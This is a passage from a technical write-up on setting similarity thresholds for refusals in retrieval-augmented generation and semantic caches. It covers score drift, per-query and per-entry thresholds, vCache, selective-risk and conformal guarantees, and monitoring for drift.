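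The share of answerable queries can also change even if the system doesn't. When the manufacturer releases the Model 400, more users will ask about it, the old manual won't cover it, and the best cut-off will rise. The share in a test set can differ from the share in real use. A developer who tunes on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions gets a cut-off of 0.805. If 90% of real questions are answerable, that cut-off refuses 54% of them instead of 16%.

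### What shifts the scores

The embedding model has the largest effect on the scale of similarity scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between random pairs of Reddit comments was 0.11 with mpnet, 0.52 with BGE, and 0.92 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences. A threshold of 0.50 would be strict for mpnet, but two random comments typically pass it with BGE.

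In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026) chose a separate similarity threshold for each of eight models. They wanted to find functions in one appliance's software, such as a microwave oven's, that developers could reuse in another appliance. Four automatic checks, such as whether two functions use the same hardware, determined which pairs were compatible. For each model, they then chose the highest threshold that kept the largest number of compatible pairs.

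| Model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.528 |
| MiniLM | 0.561 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.574 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.644 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.654 |
| BGE-small | 0.706 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.886 |
| E5-small | 0.915 |

The spread is too wide to ignore, but the individual values are less reliable. Raising a threshold can only remove pairs, so the procedure as described returns the score of the lowest-scoring compatible pair. One unusual pair can therefore determine the result. The checks don't use embeddings, so the largest number of compatible pairs should also be the same for every model. Talukder and colleagues report between 8 and 23, so the procedure they ran must differ from the one they describe. They also calibrated against the automatic checks instead of human labels, although they inspected 40 rejected pairs by hand and found 39 incompatible.

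Text length also affects similarity scores. Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut them to various lengths. With BGE, the average similarity between comments was 0.45 when they kept the first 10 words and 0.61 when they kept 150. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. The topics and authors were the same at every length, so a BGE user who changes the passage length may also need to change the threshold. However, the experiment compared texts of equal length, and the effect may differ when a short question is compared with a longer passage.

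Researchers disagree about the cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the effect to changes of meaning within a text and to the way models average over its words, not to length itself. An older result suggests that length alone can matter in some models. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that repeating "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" 100 times each, which adds length but no new meaning, raised the similarity between them from 0.06 to 0.42.

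A user's language can also affect the score. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that multilingual-E5 strongly favours documents in the query's own language, almost as much as BM25 does, while Nomic treats languages much more evenly. These results cover which documents the search returns rather than their scores, but a model favours a language by scoring its documents higher. A German question about an English manual will therefore probably score lower with multilingual-E5 than the same question in English.

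The form of the query matters as well. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, studied assistants that decide whether to bring up something a user said earlier. They tested both direct questions about a stored message and remarks made during an everyday task in which that message would help. With eight stored messages and the false-alarm rate held at 5% for each form, cosine similarity found the right message for 70% of questions but only 36% of remarks. Because each form had its own threshold, this gap means the score was less informative for remarks, not just that it was on a different scale.

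Questions about some subjects are closer together in embedding space than questions about others. Semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one, are affected by this. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour at about 0.12 for questions about code and 0.38 for conversation. With a similarity threshold of 0.80, a cache would then treat a request to sort in ascending order as a match for one to sort in descending order, yet miss paraphrases in conversation. The paper recommends thresholds of 0.90 for code and 0.75 for conversation. It describes no experiment behind these figures, so they illustrate the effect but don't establish its size. Another cache design, vCache, learns a separate threshold for each stored question.

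### Growing collections

Even with one type of query and one embedding model, the right threshold depends on how many passages the corpus contains. Suppose a question has nothing to do with the corpus, and its similarities to the N passages are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one passage scores more than z standard deviations above the mean is roughly exp(−z²/2). The best of N passages lies near the point where N × exp(−z²/2) = 1, which gives

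best irrelevant score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The table uses μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.08. The approximation omits a smaller term and is 0.03 to 0.04 too high at these sizes, so the table also gives the exact median. The last column gives the share of unrelated questions that pass a threshold of 0.70.

| Passages | Approximate best score | Exact median | Unrelated questions that pass 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.3% |
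| 100,000 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 94% |

A threshold that works almost perfectly for a corpus of ten thousand passages is nearly useless for one of ten million. To keep the pass rate for unrelated questions at 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold from about 0.65 to 0.76. The passages that answer questions don't score any higher in a larger corpus, so the system would also refuse more answerable questions.

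Chen and Wang measured this drift with real conversations. They set a cosine threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate with 8 stored messages, then enlarged the store without adding anything relevant. With 2,048 messages, the false-alarm rate rose to 87%. When they instead adjusted the threshold at each size to keep false alarms near 5%, the share of relevant messages found fell from 71% to 8%.

A threshold that rises with √(2 ln 2N), plus a margin, still produced false alarm rates as high as 66%. It was applied to standardised scores from two searches, one by embeddings and one by shared words. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but the best irrelevant word-match score grew much faster than that. The embedding scores followed the formula better on average, yet with 2,048 messages, embedding scores alone passed the threshold in 22% of cases. A threshold has to exceed nearly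 all of the best irrelevant scores, and their upper tail can grow differently from their average.

Differences between individual questions also make a single threshold less effective. With 2,048 messages and direct questions, cosine similarity ranked the right message first 44% of the time, but a single threshold that allowed 5% false alarms accepted the right message for only 7% of questions. Ranking compares a message only with other messages for the same question, while a shared threshold also compares it with the best irrelevant scores for other questions. Standardising each question's scores first raised the acceptance rate from 7% to 16%, although the 95% interval for that gain includes zero. Differences in scale therefore probably explain some of the loss, but most of it remained after standardising.

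Reimers and Gurevych showed in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) that an irrelevant passage is more likely to outrank the relevant one as the index grows. If each irrelevant passage in an index of N passages independently has a probability p of outscoring the relevant one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1), which approaches 1 as N grows. They tested this with 6,980 real search queries by adding strings of random letters to a collection of relevant passages. With their best model, a random string outranked the relevant passage for 2.1% of queries when there were 100,000 strings, and for 7.0% when there were 100 million. Some of those strings must have had fairly high scores. BM25 never ranked one above the relevant passage, because random strings rarely contain the query's words.

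The probability p also differs between queries, so a formula based on corpus size alone cannot correct every score. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Web Scale on a Budget*, estimated p for each query in image collections of up to 100 million and found that it varied over several orders of magnitude. Suppose p is one in a million for one query and one in a billion for another. With 10,000 images, both queries almost certainly return the right image first. With 10 million, the first query almost never returns it first, while the second still does 99% of the time.

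### Separate cut-offs in a social network's search

*Integrity and Junkiness Failure Handling for Embedding-based Retrieval* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's search for groups on its social network, which has used separate cut-offs. The original system discarded results below a single similarity threshold. Human raters found a failure in the top five results of 43.1% of searches, and about 70% of failures came from embedding retrieval.

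The team replaced the single threshold in three steps:

1. They ran the search for a short time without any threshold and recorded which results users clicked or acted on.
2. For each segment, they found the score that would keep a set share of those useful results. They chose the share in live tests and settled on 0.9.
3. They fitted a linear regression that predicts this score from the user's country and language, the intent of the query, and whether the user already belonged to the group in the result.

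The separate thresholds improved a standard measure of ranking quality in the top five results by 16.2% for groups that users had not joined and by 0.9% for groups they had already joined. In live tests, the share of displayed results that users clicked rose by 0.34% for groups they had not joined and by 0.86% for groups they had.

These results support separate cut-offs, but the study doesn't compare them with a better single threshold. Some of the improvement may have come simply from discarding more results. The system also filters a list of groups rather than deciding whether to answer a question. The share of failures caused by results in the wrong language didn't change, even though language was an input to the regression.

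The method also corrects for only one of the two reasons that cut-offs differ. It uses only the scores of useful results, so it adjusts to a different score scale but not to a different share of answerable queries. In the example with normal scores, keeping 90% of answerable queries gives a threshold of 0.736 for all three types, whereas Chow's rule gives 0.75, 0.805 and 0.84. The image detectors that accept 95% of familiar inputs have the same limitation.

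For some types of query, such as a search for a celebrity the user was already connected to, the team switched off embedding retrieval and relied on text matching. Switching it off for searches by person's name improved ranking quality in the top five results by 5.6% but barely changed clicks. This is the sensible choice for a type like C, where no cut-off works.

In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, the AUROC of the top score ranged from 0.497 to 0.644 when measured within each of eight subject areas. Because the score is weak even within a single area, giving each area its own threshold would help little.

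### Unequal refusals

A single threshold can also refuse some groups of users far more often than others, or improve accuracy less for them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this with classifiers on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they grouped cases by the correct label and by whether the sentences contained negation words. When the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst.

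When a model identified hair colour in CelebA photographs, its accuracy in the worst group fell as it abstained more. In that group, the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong, so a stricter threshold removed right answers first. Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a reference that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The worst group usually did worse under the real threshold than under the reference. Training the models to be about equally accurate in every group largely solved the problem, but that training required group labels.

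*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen existing gaps when a model is least certain about under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups.

The choice of confidence score matters too. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove that every group has the same coverage at every threshold if and only if the score is statistically independent of the group. They tested models that classify an image by comparing its embedding with those of text labels. The highest label score corresponds roughly to the top score in retrieval, and the difference between the two highest label scores corresponds roughly to the score gap.

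On images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with a target coverage of 80%, using the score gap left the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points below average coverage. Using the top score instead reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the top score made coverage more even for two of three models and raised the error rate by about 4 points for all three. The score gap might therefore predict failed searches better than the top score but treat groups of users less evenly. Nobody appears to have tested this in retrieval, so a developer would need to measure it.

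If the manual answers 90% of one group's queries and 20% of another's, the system should refuse the second group more often, so equal refusal rates aren't always the right goal. A better comparison is how often the system refuses each group's answerable queries. By that measure, even Chow's rule treats groups unequally. In the example with normal scores, the best thresholds refuse 16% of answerable queries in one group and 79% in another. Changing the thresholds to make those rates equal would increase the total loss. A score that better separates answerable from unanswerable queries could reduce both the loss and the inequality.

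### When one threshold is enough

The main arguments for a single threshold are that it is simple and that many systems have a narrow purpose. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) describes one such system. It searches by similarity alone only when filters on structured data, such as a food's category, fail. To choose the threshold, its developers calculated the distances between all the items in the database, tried the average and one standard deviation on either side, and kept whichever gave the best retrieval. This method is crude, and distances between stored items can differ from distances between questions and items. But the database covers only one subject, so a more elaborate method might improve retrieval little.

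One threshold is close to the best choice for a system that meets these conditions:

- The embedding model and the way of splitting documents stay the same, and the corpus doesn't grow much.
- The queries are similar in language, length and form.
- The share of answerable queries is similar for every type and stable over time.
- A wrong refusal costs about the same for every query.
- The score predicts success within each type, and not only between types.

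The conditions need only hold approximately. In the example with normal scores, the best cut-off for a type of query that is answerable 85% of the time is 0.76. Using 0.75 instead is as bad as giving 1.4 extra wrong answers per 1,000 queries, which few developers would notice.

Separate cut-offs are harder to estimate accurately, because the developer has fewer labelled queries for each one. Suppose 90% of one type's queries are answerable, and the developer labels ten queries of that type. There is a 35% chance that all ten will be answerable, in which case the formula would set a cut-off that lets the system answer everything. There is a 19% chance that exactly eight will be answerable, which would move the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.77. With so little data, a shared cut-off may well do better than separate ones, unless the types differ a great deal.

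A developer can use labelled queries from real traffic to test whether a single threshold is good enough. The developer chooses a shared threshold and a separate one for each query type on half of the queries, then compares the two approaches on the other half by total loss from errors and by how often each type's answerable queries are refused. The single threshold is good enough if separate thresholds barely reduce the loss and no type gets many more wrong refusals than the others. A new embedding model, a different passage length or a corpus ten times larger is a reason to repeat the test.

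## Thresholds that vary, and the error guarantees they can give

If a single threshold fails that test, the developer has to decide how finely to vary it. A system can keep one threshold for each type of query, calculate one for each query, or learn one for each stored item. Finer thresholds can fit the scores more closely, but any guarantee about errors depends on having enough labelled examples for each threshold.

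### One threshold per query type

The simplest way to vary the threshold is to use a lookup table with one threshold per query type. A classifier, or a rule based on a visible feature such as language, assigns the query a type, and the system compares the top score with that type's threshold. This works for differences the system can recognise when the question arrives. It can easily detect a German question about an English manual, but a question the manual doesn't answer looks like any other question about the machine.

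A type with few labelled queries can still get a usable threshold if the developer fits all the types together. A logistic regression can estimate one slope, a, from all the queries and one constant, b_t, for each type t:

log-odds of success = a × s1 + b_t

Chow's rule then gives the threshold for that type:

τ_t = [ln((1 − c)/c) − b_t] / a

In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a is 40 for every type, and b_t depends only on the share of answerable queries. This model therefore reproduces the cut-offs of 0.75, 0.805 and 0.84 with one extra number to estimate per type. It fails for a type whose scores carry no information, because it uses the same slope for every type.

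### A curve for each query

Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval*, do without types. Their Cosine Adapter is a small neural network that takes the query's embedding and produces a curve for that query alone. The curve turns a passage's cosine similarity x into a probability that the passage is relevant. For positive similarities, its most flexible form is

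P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x^k + b))

where the network sets a, b and k for each query. It learns from pairs of queries and passages labelled relevant or irrelevant, while the embedding model stays unchanged.

The system applies one threshold to the probabilities, which amounts to a different cosine threshold for each query. Suppose k is 1 and a is 20 for two questions, but b is −14 for the first and −17 for the second. An 80% probability then requires a similarity of 0.77 for the first question and 0.92 for the second.

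Rossi and colleagues tested the adapter on MS MARCO with 1,000 retrieved passages per query. They set each filter to keep 95% of the relevant passages that the search had found.

| Score filtered | Results removed | Queries left with no results |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 64.9% | 0.60% |
| Similarity divided by the query's top score | 78.9% | 0.00% |
| Cosine Adapter | 84.9% | 0.04% |

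With raw similarity, the filter often kept all 1,000 passages or none, as expected if scores for different queries are on different scales. Dividing each query's scores by its top score achieves about 70% of the adapter's improvement. Because this gives the top passage a score of 1 for every query, it can shorten a list but can never signal that the system should abstain.

The adapter was a weak signal for abstention at this setting. When the search returned only ten passages, 30% of queries had no labelled relevant passage among them, yet the adapter removed every passage for only 2.15% of queries. Raw similarity did so for 2.02%. A stricter threshold would empty more lists but also remove more relevant passages.

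A developer also needs to check the adapter's probabilities before applying Chow's rule to them. The adapter's training data had 31 irrelevant passages for each relevant one, so an output of 80% may not mean an 80% chance of relevance in a list with a different ratio.

Bacellar's predictor for multi-hop questions also learns a mapping, using up to nine features to estimate the probability that retrieval succeeds. On 514 test questions, split into ten equal groups of about 51, its estimates differed from the observed success rates by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a difference that large in groups this small, so the result isn't evidence of poor calibration.

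### One threshold per stored answer

A semantic cache can go further and learn a rule for each stored question. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, describe a cache of this kind, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its operator sets a limit δ on the share of queries that get a wrong answer. For each new question, vCache then does the following:

1. It finds the nearest stored question and their similarity s.
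2. It fits a logistic curve to that entry's history, which records earlier similarities and whether the stored answer would have been right each time. The curve is 1 / (1 + e^−γ(s − t)), where t is the similarity at which the chance of being right reaches 50% and γ is the steepness.
3. Because the history is short, it replaces t with a higher value from the estimate's confidence band and allows for the chance that the band itself is wrong. This gives a cautious estimate p of the chance that the stored answer is right.
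4. It calls the language model with probability τ and otherwise reuses the stored answer.
5. After a call, it compares the new answer with the stored one and adds the result to the entry's history. If they differ, it also stores the new question as a new entry.

The formula for τ follows from the error limit. vCache counts the model's new answer as right by definition, so an error requires both reuse and a wrong stored answer. The chance of that is (1 − τ)(1 − p). Keeping it at or below δ requires

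τ ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − p)

If a hit has a 95% chance of being correct and the error limit is 1%, τ is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.80, so the system must call the model 80% of the time. With a 98% chance, it must call the model half the time, and with a chance of 99% or above, it can always reuse the answer.

The limit applies to all queries, including those that go to the model. In the 95% example, 5% of the reused answers are wrong. The overall error rate is 1% only because the cache reuses an answer for one query in five.

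Schroeder and colleagues found evidence for separate thresholds when they estimated the best threshold for each entry on 45,000 classification prompts. The estimates ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. Right and wrong reuses had nearly the same average similarity, 0.84 and 0.85, so a single threshold could hardly separate them. Some of the range is probably noise, since each estimate is based on one entry's short history. In another of their tests, even the two entries with the most observations had only 42 and 33.

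They also compared several rules on 60,000 chat prompts, made by having a language model paraphrase 3,500 real ones.

| Rule | Wrong answers, share of all queries | Queries answered from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold of 0.99 | 2.5% | 37% |
| One threshold learned during use | 2.5% | 26% |
| Learned threshold per entry, no guarantee | 2.6% | 70% |
| Learned curve per entry, no guarantee | 2.1% | 68% |
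| vCache with a 5% limit | 2.0% | 54% |

At nearly the same error rate, separate thresholds almost doubled the share of queries that the cache could answer. Adding the guarantee reduced that gain, as the last two rows show. Across all their tests, Schroeder and colleagues report up to 12.5 times as many cache hits as with static thresholds, and error rates up to 26 times lower.

### Too few labels per entry

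Later tests found much smaller benefits. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, rebuilt vCache's decision rule line by line and ran it on the same chat benchmark. With a 5% error limit, the cache answered only 3.4% of queries and gave wrong answers to 0.15% of all queries. They attribute the low answer rate to each entry needing four labels of its own before the cache can reuse it.

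Their setup probably makes the slow start worse. It adds every request to the cache, whereas vCache's published algorithm adds a question only if the stored answer was wrong. Because every paraphrase is stored separately, each entry is the nearest neighbour of fewer new questions and collects labels more slowly.

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) reports a milder form of the same weakness. With a 1% error limit, vCache answered 16.4% of the chat queries. Over three sets of queries in random order, its error rate was only 12% to 55% of the rate the operator allowed, and 33% to 64% of its decisions involved entries with fewer than four labels.

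Their alternative, Surplus, returns to a coarser rule. It shares evidence among paraphrases of the same question, ranks queries by estimated risk, and reuses answers in that order until the estimated overall error approaches the limit. At the 1% limit, it answered 25.5% of the chat queries. On a set of prompts sorted by type, however, vCache answered slightly more than Surplus (38.9% against 36.4%) and also stayed within the limit.

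### Agreement with the model and truth

In vCache's guarantee that at most 1% of answers are wrong, "wrong" means that a stored answer doesn't match what the model would reply now. If the model makes the same mistake both times, the cache records a correct hit.

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a vCache-style cache for Qwen3-8B, which was answering multi-hop questions from a knowledge base whose facts changed over time. The model was right 37.9% of the time without the cache and 37.7% with it. The cache barely reduced accuracy, but its 2% error limit did not mean that 98% of answers were correct.

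Zhou and colleagues also point out that vCache has no procedure for retiring an entry when the facts change. In their test, it gave only 30 outdated answers per 10,000 queries, mainly because it rarely answered from the cache.

### Refusing instead of reusing

A retrieval system that refuses to answer cannot copy vCache directly. When vCache does not reuse a cached answer, it calls the model, which answers the user and also provides a label without extra work. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, and nobody learns whether the withheld answer would have been right unless a person checks.

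Random exploration also makes little sense for refusals. If an answer had a 95% chance of being correct and the error limit were 1%, vCache's formula would make the system refuse four times out of five, so a user who repeated a question might get a refusal and then an answer. The answers it gave would still be wrong 5% of the time. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the system should always answer such a question.

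Learning a threshold for each passage would require many labels. Four per passage in Shanivendra's tax corpus would mean labelling about 42,000 questions, and four labels are only enough for vCache to start fitting a curve. A passage may also answer some questions and merely resemble others, so its labelled history would mix very different cases.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

For refusals, the developer usually has labelled queries and wants a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold that meets the target on those queries. But this favours thresholds at which the sample happened to contain few errors, so the error rate is often higher on new queries.

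Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allows for this. It is called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR):

1. Sort the m labelled queries by confidence score and start with the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the queries n that the system would answer at this threshold and the errors k among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate. This is the rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ/⌈log₂ m⌉.
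4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more queries. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat ⌈log₂ m⌉ times and keep the lowest threshold that passed.

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Dividing δ by the number of steps accounts for the risk that any one of the thresholds tried looks good by luck. If no threshold passes, the system has to abstain on everything.

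The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but with a poor score the system can answer few inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a good score and about 5,000 labelled examples to classify CIFAR-10 images. With a target of 1% error at 99.9% confidence, their classifier answered 78.6% of new images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

Bacellar found that retrieval is harder. For 40.7% of 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, the search missed at least one needed passage. Bacellar split the questions in half at random 2,000 times, using one half to fit the predictor and choose a threshold, and the other to measure the failure rate among answered questions. The table compares the obvious method with SGR at 90% confidence.

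| Target failure rate | Obvious method: missed target | Obvious method: coverage | SGR: missed target | SGR: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.1% | 79.5% | 6.3% | 64.1% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 42.2% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 15% | 67.3% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

A threshold tuned on past data missed its target in 56% to 67% of the re-splits, and missed by more than two percentage points in 30% to 46% of all re-splits. SGR missed less often than the 10% it allowed, even though Bacellar used the same half to fit the predictor and choose the threshold, which the theory doesn't strictly permit. But SGR reduced coverage, and for a target of 20% it found no acceptable threshold in 60% of the re-splits.

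Some loss of coverage is unavoidable with any method. If μ is the error rate with no abstention and α is the target, the system gains most when every refused query would have been an error. Even then, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows, it must refuse at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all queries. For MuSiQue and a target of 20%, this is 0.207/0.80, or 26%, so no method could answer more than 74% of questions. Lack of labels and an imperfect score account for the rest of the drop to 9%. Calculating this minimum takes only an estimate of the overall error rate, and it can save a developer from pursuing an impossible target.

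### The price in labels

With a threshold fixed in advance, 59 labeled answers without an error are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. One error raises the requirement to 93 answers, and two raise it to 124. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% at the same confidence takes 299 answers without an error.

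A good system can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 2%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row is only 30%. Only answered queries count, so a system with 60% coverage needs about 98 labelled queries to get 59 answers. Searching for the threshold requires even more answers. With 500 labelled queries, SGR allows for nine search steps, and a threshold then needs 102 answers without an error to pass.

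Each query type needs its own labels. For ten types, 95% confidence in each guarantee separately requires at least 590 error-free answers, or 59 per type. To be 95% confident that all ten guarantees hold together, the developer can split the 5% chance of failure evenly among them, which requires 104 answers per type, or 1,040 in total. Collecting that many for a rare type may take months.

### Conformal guarantees

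Conformal methods also use labelled queries to set a threshold. They need no assumption about the distribution of the scores, but they do require the labelled queries and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent queries from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

Conformal risk control is the version closest to abstention. *CARE* (2026), which uses it for medical summaries, gives the theorem for a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold rises. For abstention, let the loss be 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. With n labelled queries, the method takes the lowest threshold at which

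(number of wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next query is then at most α. In the earlier table of ten queries, a target of α = 0.2 allows at most one wrong answer, since one gives 2/11, or 0.18, and two give 3/11, or 0.27. The lowest threshold in the table that meets this limit is 0.66.

Like vCache's, this guarantee limits the share of all queries that get a wrong answer. If the system answers 60% of queries and 20% of all queries get a wrong answer, a third of its answers are wrong. The theorem doesn't apply directly to selective risk (the share of answers that are wrong), which can rise with the threshold, as it did between 0.66 and 0.78 in that table.

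Conformal risk control can also need fewer labels. Nineteen labelled queries without a wrong answer are enough for α = 0.05, compared with 59 for the earlier guarantee. It needs fewer because it controls an average over many possible sets of labelled queries, so any one set can still give a bad threshold. In *TRACE* (2026), which applies the method to an AI agent's cache, the average loss was below the target in all eight settings, but only 62% to 75% of the 400 random splits in each setting met the target. A developer who will calibrate once and then deploy the system may prefer the earlier guarantee.

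Kotte tested these stricter guarantees on language-model tasks such as question answering and extracting names. At strict targets, the simplest bound could certify a threshold in 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score. A more refined method raised this to 80. Most failures occurred because error rates were well above the target, which a better bound cannot fix.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a guarantee can cover the search, the final answer or the refusals. TRAQ (2024), which Bacellar cites, uses conformal prediction to guarantee correctness for the whole process. In general, a guarantee can cover both the search and the answer by dividing the allowed error between them. If the search misses the needed passage for at most 5% of queries, and the model misreads the passage after a successful search for at most another 5%, then at most 10% of queries fail.

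A system can instead limit refusals of answerable questions, as Chandradevan and colleagues did, but their predictor then let most unanswerable questions through.

### Guarantees for groups and for single queries

An overall error guarantee can hold even when one group of queries gets much worse answers than the rest. If 80% of queries have a 2% error rate and the other 20% have a 17% error rate, the overall rate is 5%. Group-wise conformal methods prevent this by choosing a threshold from each group's labelled queries, so the guarantee holds within every group.

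A question can belong to two groups, for example if it is in German and about repairs. If the error rate is the share of all queries answered wrongly, the system can apply the stricter of the two groups' thresholds and keep both guarantees, because raising a threshold never adds wrong answers, though the system will refuse more questions. This is unsafe with selective risk, because the stricter threshold might remove mostly right answers.

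Without assumptions about how queries relate to each other, a system that divides the groups down to single queries can't give an exact guarantee for each one unless it refuses nearly everything. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved theorems of this kind for conformal prediction.

Suppose that queries vary so finely that none ever occurs twice, and that a method guarantees an error rate of at most 5% for every query, whatever the data are like. The method must then refuse every query at least 95% of the time, even one that the system always answers correctly. To see why, imagine a second world that differs only in a tiny region around that query, where the system is always wrong. If one query in a billion falls in this region, 500 labelled queries will almost certainly include none of them. The method therefore receives the same data in both worlds and must behave the same way.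 To meet its guarantee in the second world, it can answer in that region at most 5% of the time, so it must refuse the query at least 95% of the time in the first world too.

vCache's theorem does cover every individual prompt, and assumptions make this possible. Schroeder and colleagues assume that prompts come independently from one distribution and that a rising logistic curve correctly describes each entry. The curve can be wrong for a question such as "How fast does the Model 300 spin?". The same question about the Model 400 may have a higher similarity to it than a faithful paraphrase does, although it needs a different answer. For such an entry, the chance of being right can fall as similarity rises. Frias's audit, in which reversed instructions usually scored higher than faithful restatements, suggests that this may be common.

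### What breaks a guarantee

Calibration on past queries doesn't guarantee the error rate on new ones if the source has changed. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the error rate without abstention exceeded the target. The error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold after each labelled result also failed in 14 cases at each of the seven adjustment speeds tested. But when the data changed gradually, this method reduced violations from 60% to 4%.

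Cui and colleagues calibrated a conformal threshold on the first 10% of a set of queries sorted by type and never updated it. By the end of the set, the error rate was 11 to 13 times the limit.

A group's guarantee can fail if the classifier assigns queries to the wrong type, even when the queries themselves haven't changed. In the example with normally distributed scores, the type with 90% answerable queries has a selective risk of about 2% at its threshold of 0.75. If one in ten queries with this label really belongs to the type with 20% answerable queries, the label's selective risk rises to 3.7%, and 43% of the answers to the misassigned queries are wrong. If the developer calibrates with the classifier's labels, including its mistakes, the guarantee can hold for all the queries the classifier puts in that group, but it doesn't cover the misassigned queries on their own.

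A new embedding model also ends the guarantee. The developer can keep the labels for whether the corpus contains an answer, but must run the searches again and check the new results and answers. A new language model requires new labels for whether its answers are correct, even if the searches stay the same. Adding documents can change the scores, and it can also change the labels because a question that had no answer in the corpus may now have one.

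Regular checks can reveal these changes. If a person checks a random 5% of answers and finds three errors, the system has probably given about 60 wrong answers. This estimate needs no model of the scores and remains unbiased when the queries change, but it is rough because it is based on only three errors. The developer should also check a random sample of refusals, since checks on answers cannot detect a rise in false refusals.

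An alarm based on these checks should give wrong answers more weight than right ones. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the error rate rises from 5% to 25%. This makes a wrong answer five times as likely but a right answer only about a fifth less likely, so an error is much stronger evidence of a change. The best running score adds about seven points for an error, subtracts one for a right answer and never goes below zero. With about one false alarm per 160,000 checked answers, this score detects the change after 41 checked answers, while equal weights take 5.7 times as long. If 5% of answers are checked, the system will have given about 820 answers before the alarm sounds.

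## Checking whether the retrieved passages answer the question

Changing the threshold doesn't help when the question about the Model 400's spin speed scores as high as the same question about the Model 300. A system can instead check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. Rerankers, entailment models and language models can all do this, though they need different amounts of compute.

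### Models that read the text

An embedding model turns each passage into a point before any question arrives, so it can't adjust that point to the detail a user will care about. A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, processes the question and one passage as a single text. It can compare every word of the question with every word of the passage, so a passage about "Model 300" can score lower when the question is about "Model 400". Because the model has to run once for each pair, systems use it only on a short list from the embedding search. Its score normally still measures relevance, and a relevant passage may not contain the answer.

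An entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, can check a drafted answer such as "the wool programme takes 40 minutes" against the retrieved passages. This tests the answer the user would see, but the system must generate it first. *SURE-RAG* labels the evidence as supporting, refuting or insufficient, and abstains when support is absent. It matched a strong cross-encoder, though on artificially constructed test data.

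A language-model judge reads the question and all the passages together and assesses whether the passages are enough to answer the question, without needing a draft answer. Because it reads the passages together, it can combine facts from two of them, as the down-jacket question requires.

Like search scores, reranking scores can signal when to abstain. *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 embedding models and cross-encoders on six datasets, with ten candidate passages per query. It measured how much abstention improved average ranking quality for the remaining queries, on a scale where 0 is random refusal and 100 is refusal with perfect knowledge. On average, abstention scored 27.5 when based on the top reranking score, 28.5 when based on the standard deviation of the scores, and 37.4 when based on a linear regression on all ten scores.

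With one of the models, the regression needed an average of only 38 labelled queries to outperform the standard deviation. It did slightly worse when fitted on one dataset and applied to the others (27.8 against 30.4). The study tested how well a model ordered the ten passages, not whether any of them answered the question.

### Sufficient context

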